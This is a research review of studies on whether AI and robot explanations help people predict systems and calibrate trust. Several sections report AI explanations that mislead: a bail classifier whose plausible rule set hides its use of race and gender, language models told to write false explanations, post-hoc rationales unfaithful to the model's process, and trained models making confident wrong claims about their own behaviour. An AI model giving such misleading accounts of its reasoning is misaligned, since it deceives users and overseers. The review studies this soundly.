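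A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and a visible formula did not make them worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment's odd features. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. A visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who saw one.

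Another possible explanation is that, in the first two experiments, people who could predict the model well had just entered an inflated price, and this influenced their own estimate. But the effect was still there in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this cannot fully explain it.

These results come from one simple model and from people who were not property experts, but they show that predicting a machine and correcting it are different skills. Anyone who can do the sum can predict this model, but catching its mistake also requires knowing something about apartments and looking closely at the specific one.

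### Language models that explain themselves

A language model's explanations of its answers could help people predict what it will say next, even if they don't reflect how it actually reached those answers. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), with 28 student volunteers and GPT-4, a 2023 model that is far behind current systems.

Participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone changed them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In its explanation, GPT-4 mentioned the differences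 in shape and weight, which suggests that it would answer yes to the follow-up. But it also mentioned that the game would damage the Oscars, which suggests that it would still answer no.

Correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which closes about 5% of the gap to perfect prediction. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, and practice or chance could account for it. The change varied across the seven ways of writing the follow-up questions, from a gain of 6 points for questions that added background facts to a loss of 2 points for questions written by GPT-3.5, although Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" prediction for people as well as for models. For questions that reversed an assumption, as the one about the Oscars did, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

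The participants also wrote down how they had made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, people had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

### Language models as predictors

The other three 2026 studies had no human participants. Language models made the predictions, which is much cheaper and allows thousands of trials.

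In February, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict what they would do. They studied 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. For every model studied, explanations improved predictions on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which closed 11.0% to 36.5% of the gap to perfect prediction. On average, they closed 43% of the gap on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

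Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the drop as evidence that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But nearly 90% of the gain remained, so most of it seems to come from having any sensible set of reasons for the answer.

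The form of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared six kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small open models would answer the second question in each pair. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly. The table gives the lowest and highest gain in accuracy among the three models.

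| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to +0.6 |

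The fluent version did much worse than the plain template that quoted the influential sentence, so an explanation can be easy to read without being useful. The large gain from written reasoning should be treated with some caution, because reasoning written by Llama 3 raised correct predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points but also raised correct predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Much of the reasoning must therefore have been information about the passage that would help people predict any competent reader's answers. In the January study, reasoning written before the answer was no better than a justification written afterwards, so the ranking of explanation types may depend on the task.

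*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) examined odd behaviour in more natural conversations, where causes are harder to guess. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help a predictor model judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

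Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using thousands of these experiments as examples. Five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made predictions from the conversation alone and then with an explanation added. The models' explanations did not help before training. After training, they improved the weakest simulators' predictions but made the strongest simulators' predictions worse. The trained models' explanations included confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and many of these were wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on these statements could reduce its accuracy more.

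This does not contradict the February result. Mayne and colleagues asked models to classify short, tidy descriptions in which a few features determine the answer. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was unexpected, so a plausible explanation was more likely to be wrong.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Only the January study had people and models predict answers to the same questions. On average, explanations raised prediction scores by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 2 points for people.

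Most of that difference comes from the scoring. The models could skip a question, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of questions without explanations and 92% with them. Its overall score rose by 15 points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. The explanations mainly made it answer more often, so the models' gains are not directly comparable with people's.

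A better check is whether people and models make the same predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them, and the more capable GPT-4.1 agreed on about 57% either way. This is low agreement for questions with only two possible answers. Two predictors whose mistakes were unrelated, one right 61% of the time and the other 80%, would also agree on about 57%. The figures give little reason to think that the same questions are hard for people and models, or that the same explanations mislead both.

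In the August study, whether the trained explanations helped or did harm depended on the choice of simulator. Nobody has shown which simulator, if any, resembles a human reader. Models also process every word of an explanation and can refer back to all of it, while Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember theirs. Hong and Roth acknowledge in their June study that how closely model predictions match human thinking is an open question.

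For now, when an explanation improves a model's predictions of what a machine will do, this shows only that the explanation contains information some reader can use. Researchers have to test people to find out whether people will use it, and the one 2026 study that did so found little improvement in their predictions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to explain step by step how each device worked and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because writing the explanations had exposed gaps that people had not noticed. The drop was larger for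 devices than for facts such as the capitals of countries, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can work out while looking at a device for what they know about it.

A machine's explanation could easily make people overestimate how well they understand the machine, since a list of important features makes sense while it is on the screen. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion of explanatory depth in 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants studied feature scores for individual predictions and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. As in the original experiments on the illusion, they rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

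In Hong and Roth's January study, explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose by only 2 points. This looks like the same illusion, but participants were seeing the questions for a second time, which could by itself have made them more confident.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve prediction. The researchers also did not find that students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a weak link between ratings and understanding is still possible.

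## What did people make of a robot that explained how it opened a bottle?

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles and displays the basis of its decisions as it works. They tested which displays made people trust the robot more and which helped them predict what it would do next. The same people did both tests, so the study also shows whether trust rises with the ability to predict the robot.

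### How the robot worked

Many medicine bottles have a safety lock, so a person has to push down on the cap or pinch it before it will turn. A push hardly shows on video, so the researchers had people wear a glove with 26 force sensors while they opened bottles. They collected 64 demonstrations on three bottles: one without a lock, one with a push-and-twist lock and one with a pinch-and-twist lock.

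A program worked out a grammar from the order of the actions in these demonstrations. The grammar of a language describes which strings of words make a sentence. Here the "words" are actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and a "sentence" is a complete sequence for opening a bottle. When a sequence can continue in several ways, the grammar gives each a probability. A planner that uses the grammar can choose a next action that fits the actions so far, but it doesn't take into account what the gripper is touching.

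The force readings go into a separate model of touch. A gripper and a human hand produce very different readings, so a neural network first converts the gripper's position and forces into the equivalent state of a human hand, then predicts what a person would do next. The touch model responds to the cap's current state but doesn't plan ahead.

The full system combines the two models. At each step, it takes the touch model's probabilities for the next action, rules out any sequence that the grammar doesn't allow, and picks the most probable action that remains.

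The robot tried 31 times to open each of five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations. The full system succeeded significantly more often than the grammar or the touch model alone, and those two did not differ reliably overall. Touch mattered most for the pinch lock, where the touch model did better than the grammar. The touch model did worse on the new bottles, while the grammar did about as well as on the others.

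Each model also supplied a display that changed in real time beside the video of the robot. The symbolic display showed the planner's sequence of actions as the robot carried it out. The touch display was a picture of the gripper, with its palm coloured from green for no force to red for strong force.

### Five groups of students

The experiment divided 150 students into five groups of 30. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw the symbolic display, the touch display or both. After each video, the last group read a short text that summed up why the robot had succeeded or failed, for example by listing how many times it had pushed and twisted the cap. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves from the robot's action plan.

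Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once at opening the same bottle. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle, which paused after each action so they could predict the next one from eight options: push, pinch, pull, twist, grasp the cap, release the cap, move the left arm back to the grasping position, or do nothing. Nobody saw explanations during this attempt, so participants had to rely on what they had already learned. Edmonds and colleagues give the group averages in their supplement.

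| Shown with the first two videos | Trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Someone guessing at random would have predicted 12.5% of the actions, so even people without explanations had learned a lot from two videos. The symbolic display raised trust by about 10 points (p = 0.027) and correct predictions by 16 points (p = 0.004). The combined display raised both by about the same amounts (p = 0.019 for trust and 0.002 for prediction), so adding touch made almost no difference. The text summary raised correct predictions by 11 points (p = 0.036) but did not raise trust. The touch display had no significant effect on either.

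People trusted the robot less with the text summary than with the symbolic display, but the experiment can't show why, because the two differed in timing, level of detail and format. It therefore can't establish what Edmonds and colleagues conclude, that people need to see the robot's plan in symbolic form, closely tied in time to what the robot is doing. A group that saw the symbolic display after the video would have helped to separate the effects of the three differences.

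The study could also easily have missed a modest benefit from the touch display, since each group had just 30 people. Trust was 4 points higher with the touch display than with no explanation, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The symbolic display did not significantly outperform the touch display on either measure.

The researchers also point out that the parts of a system that make it perform well aren't necessarily the parts that make people trust it. Touch clearly improved the robot's performance, but people who saw only the symbolic display of its plan trusted the robot about as much as people who also saw the touch display. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing displays by trust ratings. The symbolic display leaves out the forces that also determined the robot's actions, so a designer who dropped the touch display because it didn't increase trust might remove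 the only sign that the gripper was pressing too weakly to release the lock.

### What the ratings leave open

All five groups watched the same videos of the same robot, so differences in its ability can't explain the differences in trust. The explanations could still have made trust more accurate if people who didn't get them underestimated the robot. The researchers had tested the robot 31 times on each bottle, but they didn't compare its success rate with people's ratings. The study is therefore evidence that some explanations raise trust, but not that they make it more accurate.

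Asking people to predict what the robot will do is a simulation test, which measures understanding. Edmonds and colleagues treat the accuracy of these predictions as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. But a person might correctly predict that a robot will twist a locked cap without pushing it first, and for that reason not trust it to open the bottle. In the study, people who read the text summary predicted the robot's actions better without trusting it more.

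People's understanding may have been quite limited. Opening a bottle involves repeating a short cycle: grasp, push, twist, release and move back. The symbolic display named these steps, including the push, which is hard to see on video, and participants then had to identify the steps by name in the test. They could have done well by learning the cycle and the names of its steps, without knowing how the robot chose its actions. A test on a bottle with a different lock, or on an attempt that was going wrong, would have revealed more about their understanding.

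The results for prediction are also statistically stronger than those for trust. Comparing five groups in pairs takes ten comparisons, and a common, strict correction for this divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, to 0.005. The effects of the symbolic and combined displays on prediction meet that threshold, but none of the effects on trust do. The correction can miss real effects, however, and an overall test across the five groups did find a difference in trust (p = 0.026). There is probably some effect on trust, but its size is very uncertain. For the combined display, the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 20 points.

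The researchers recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the touch display. Only two groups saw that display, so the exclusions probably removed some of the less attentive people from those groups and nobody from the others. This could have inflated the results for the combined display, but it can't explain the results for the symbolic display, which were almost as good.

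Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. But other robot studies have tested some of what it left out, including whether trust changes with the robot's ability and whether an explanation's effect lasts.

### A robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied the robot's ability as well as its explanations. Online participants searched a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and declared it safe or dangerous. Participants then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. This took about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again. Each person did three missions of eight buildings.

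One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong. Some participants received only the recommendation. Others were also told how confident the robot was, as a percentage, or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. The analysis included 140 people.

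| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Perfect, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
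| Perfect, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Without explanations, people trusted the perfect robot about 2 points more than the faulty one. With confidence figures, this gap almost disappeared. Judging by the ratings alone, the explanations made people's trust much less well calibrated, because they trusted a robot with a broken camera about as much as one that never made a mistake.

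People who received explanations made better decisions, however. They were right more often than the roughly 83% they would have achieved by always following the faulty robot, while people without explanations were right less often than that. Assuming one recommendation in six was wrong, people without explanations accepted about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, while people given confidence figures accepted about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. These are rough estimates, since people who died repeated some buildings, but they suggest that people given confidence figures were much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The share of recommendations that people followed did not change significantly, so a study that measured only compliance would have missed this improvement.

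The explanations worked because they contained signs that the robot might be wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up a suspicious conversation. This conflict lowered the robot's stated confidence, and people who saw the sensor readings could notice the conflict themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful. That seems reasonable, since a single rating of trust in the robot's ability can't distinguish between believing its verdicts and valuing the information that shows when to doubt them.

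*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) supports this interpretation. The robot weighed its sensor readings using a POMDP, a mathematical model for making decisions when the true state of the world is uncertain. The report shares much of its data with the first, but adds an explanation that gave readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. People could work out from experience that the camera was unreliable, but they had no way to check its reports that there were no gunmen. With this explanation, trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 and 74.0% of decisions were correct, about the same as with no explanation. So people did not trust the robot more merely because it gave reasons.

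The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tested the two-sensor explanation and the version without explanations first, then added the more useful explanations in a second round, so they did not randomly assign everyone from a single pool. All the people they excluded for incomplete data had also been in groups with explanations. Judging by the group sizes, they excluded roughly a fifth of those assigned to the more useful explanations, and those who remained may have been more careful than average. The gains are probably too large for this to explain all of them, but they may be overstated.

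Wang and colleagues measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood the robot's decisions. When the robot was faulty, showing its confidence as a percentage raised this rating from 3.66 to 5.51 out of 7, although a percentage doesn't explain how the robot reached a decision. People who saw only the percentage could not tell that the camera was the problem.

### When the robot is no longer new

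Edmonds and colleagues asked people to rate their trust after only two videos. An explanation may matter less once people have seen more of what a robot does. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while monitoring a small robot as it crossed a map about a metre square on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Everyone did this with three maps, and the robot made an error on two of them.

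The researchers measured behavioural trust by how much attention people paid to the game. People who feel able to leave the robot alone can press more keys and crash their snake less often. People with the explanation did both on the first two maps, but the groups performed about equally on the third. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the explanation helped while the robot was unfamiliar, and that the other group later learned the same thing from experience.

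The evidence for this is fairly weak. The effect of the explanation varied significantly across the maps (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for crashes), but the differences between the groups on individual maps were not significant. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map, rather than experience, could explain the change. Over the whole experiment, the explanation had no main effect on behaviour.

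The explanation had no main effect on the questionnaires either, but errors clearly lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and of their trust in it. The explanation may even have strengthened the effect of the errors. People agreed most strongly that the robot was malfunctioning when they had received the explanation and then seen an error. They knew that the robot was supposed to avoid the square, so they could recognise that something had gone wrong.

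Explanations may also have effects that take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called, because it was helping someone else leave the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others saw a message that gave the reason. The robot became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

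| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely in the group that received it and only partly in the group that didn't. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). The benefit was much smaller on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

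The robot had a good reason to refuse in this case, so the recovery was arguably deserved. But no group received a false or irrelevant excuse, and the comparison message, "I'm busy", was rather curt. Players might have forgiven the robot after any polite sentence about as long as the explanation.

### Recent studies of prediction and satisfaction

The work of Edmonds and colleagues led de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, to try real-time displays for a robot that finds its way around furniture. In virtual reality, 24 people watched the robot move for three seconds at a time and then ranked five objects by their importance to its decisions. In some rounds, the objects had glowing outlines, thicker for those that influenced the robot's speed more. People ranked the objects significantly better with the outlines.

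This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The scores that set the thickness of the outlines also defined the correct ranking, so people who had seen the outlines only needed to remember which were thickest. The result shows that non-experts can read the display, but not that they could predict where the robot would go next, which is what Edmonds and colleagues asked their participants to do.

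*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* did test this, though with an artificial agent whose behaviour was unfamiliar to participants. In this 2025 experiment, people watched part of the agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. They were significantly more accurate after explanations produced by the paper's new method than with no explanation or with two simpler kinds, and the study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by human experts. Like the bottle experiment, it found that explanations can improve prediction. However, participants made their second prediction straight after reading about the behaviour in question, whereas the students in the bottle experiment had to apply what they had learned to a new attempt.

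Other robot studies rely on questionnaires. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and staff watched a mobile robot with and without explanations. With explanations, trust ratings rose by 16.7% and understanding ratings by 23.3%. Like the trust ratings in the bottle experiment, these figures show that people responded well to the explanations, but not whether the extra trust was justified.

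*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) shows how hard such ratings can be to interpret. It compared three kinds of explanation from an assistive robot and found a correlation of 0.949 between people's trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. Satisfaction scores account for about 90% of the variation in trust scores. Satisfying explanations may have produced the trust, but people who liked the robot may also have rated everything about it highly. The correlation is so high that the two questionnaires may largely be measuring the same general impression.

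## Do explanations raise trust whether or not it is deserved?

People report slightly more trust in AI systems that are more explainable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, explainability and trust share only about 4% of their variation. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, the same correlation would mean a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. A random person who received explanations would then report more trust than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

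Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38.

It is hard to tell what kind of evidence went into the average. Atf and Lewis searched for computer science papers that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", got 1,305 results, and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed. They sort these by topic and by type of explanation, but don't say how many were experiments that gave explanations to only some participants. In an ordinary survey, people who like a system may rate it as both explainable and trustworthy, even if neither rating influences the other. Atf and Lewis also write that 30 of the 90 studies used qualitative methods such as interviews, which don't normally produce a correlation.

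Even if all 90 had been good experiments, the correlation could not show that the extra trust was deserved, because it doesn't account for how well each system worked. Explanations that raise trust in good and bad systems alike would also produce a positive correlation. The experiment with the bottle-opening robot also didn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

Explanations have also raised trust ratings in recent experiments. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated their trust in a program that searches for good settings, before and after they received explanations. Trust rose whether the explanations were rules, pictures or ordinary language, though some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity with the program. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added a language model's written explanations to visual ones. This raised trust ratings, and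 a mediation analysis linked about 94% of the rise to people's feeling that they understood the system better. But people often overestimate how well they understand a machine, so a rise in trust that depends on this feeling may not be deserved.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examined whether people's trust was appropriate in two studies of a predictive policing system. One type of explanation raised trust ratings in the first study, but no type improved any measure of appropriate trust in either study.

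### Explanations that say nothing

Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by giving people a "placebic" explanation, which adds no information and is named after the placebo in medicine. Shymanski and colleagues tested a chess assistant that gave some learners the explanation "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the assistant had just recommended the move. It gave others the explanation "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which they could use in later games.

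The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request without a reason and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said only that she had to make copies.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third was told that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional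 values, and was shown how certain the app was.

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference between 2 and 9 people is probably not due to chance, but the groups are too small to show that empty and real explanations work equally well. Twice as many people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm when given real explanations as when given empty ones. The empty explanations also had some content. One told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and some of those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

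A larger experiment found less benefit from empty explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Useful explanations gave a reason that applied to other cases, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Empty ones said only that the best age depended on the facts provided. In a later test without explanations, people's answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none.

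People were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. But people who read empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who read none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be. These ratings measure satisfaction, not trust, but they suggest that an empty explanation doesn't always make a good impression. The researchers also cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

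### Explanations that leave out what matters

An explanation can be informative and still hide the most important fact about a system. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that labelled defendants as risky or not risky to release on bail, and the hidden fact was that it used race and gender. Of the 37 details available about each defendant, 47 law students had unanimously named these two as the ones that such a system should not use. The classifier also ignored two details that the students most wanted it to use: whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had missed a court date.

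The researchers then produced three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the classifier and gave the same label for at least 97% of defendants. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see one of these explanations or the classifier's actual rules, and asked them whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| Rules the students saw | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|
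| The classifier's actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 88% |

An explanation can omit race and still match the classifier's labels because other facts about a person are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. If a classifier uses only fact A, and fact B always has the same value as A, then a rule that uses only B will give the same labels as the classifier, even though the classifier never uses B. A high rate of agreement therefore does not make an explanation faithful. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most of them still trusted the classifier.

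With only about ten students per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 70% or 88% is very large. Trust changed with the content of the explanations. The students trusted a bad classifier because they paid attention to an explanation that misinformed them about it.

### False explanations from language models

Language models can write a convincing reason for almost any answer. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters and judge headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some suggestions came with no explanation, some with the model's explanation, and some with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the types (p = 0.60).

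When people rated responses one at a time, they did not mark down false explanations, and may not have noticed them. But responses with no explanation scored about as well, so these ratings don't show that explanations, true or false, raised trust. When people instead ranked responses side by side, they placed false explanations below the model's ordinary ones but above a response with only a statement that the model had thought carefully. Outside experiments, people usually see one response at a time, so Sharma and colleagues expect real reactions to be more like the separate ratings.

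The comparison is limited because the ordinary explanations were "genuine" only in the sense that nobody had told the model to lie. They too may not have described how it chose the headline. Participants also had nothing at stake.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared explanations of an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Some people saw the text that the model DeepSeek R1 had generated before it answered. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how R1 reached the answer. In 83% of cases, people said this argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own text, though that text may not fully reflect how R1 reached the answer either.

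### More information after a disappointing result

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how the amount of explanation affects trust. In an online course, students graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. The 103 learners in the analysis each received one of three versions of their result. The shortest gave only the final grade. The second added a paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for bias. The longest also listed the original grades from other students and showed how the algorithm had changed them.

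The learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify those whose grade was clearly lower than they expected. The table shows average trust in the grading system on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Information provided | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

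When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the grading procedure removed this difference, but also showing the original grades brought it back. Averaged over all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust, so a study that didn't measure expectations would have missed the pattern.

Kizilcec suggests that the original grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. Learners did report understanding the system less well with the longest version than with the medium one. The evidence is fairly weak, because each figure in the table comes from only part of a group of 30 to 39 people. Information affected disappointed learners differently from the others (p = 0.035), but Kizilcec reports no direct test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72.

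The extra trust may have been deserved, since earlier research had found that adjusting grades this way makes them more accurate. But Kizilcec did not check whether each learner's grade was fair, and the same explanation would have reassured someone whose grade really was unfair. It mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have evaluated, so it may have raised trust partly by sounding careful.

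*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that a fuller explanation can reduce trust. It tested explanations from software that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, while explanations of why the software chose one action over a particular alternative led to higher trust. The software was trustworthy, so the loss of trust was undeserved. The researchers suspect the full explanations were too long or complicated.

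### Explanations that rightly lower trust

Many researchers don't think explanations should always raise trust. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and others, who argue that models people can inspect may create distrust as well as trust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". On this view, an explanation of a bad system should make people trust the system less.

The bail study gives some support to this view. Students who saw an explanation that included race and gender trusted the classifier about as little as those who saw its actual rules. No group judged the classifier without any information, so the study can't show how much the explanation lowered trust. But it shows that explanations don't automatically create trust. Wang, Pynadath and Hill found the same with one of the explanations their faulty robot gave.

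The best evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which 800 people each saw one moral judgment that an AI had made about a picture and a short text. The AI's reasoning either was sound or contained a flaw that the researchers had added: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People said whether they saw an error, then rated how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they would trust the system with similar ones.

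| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

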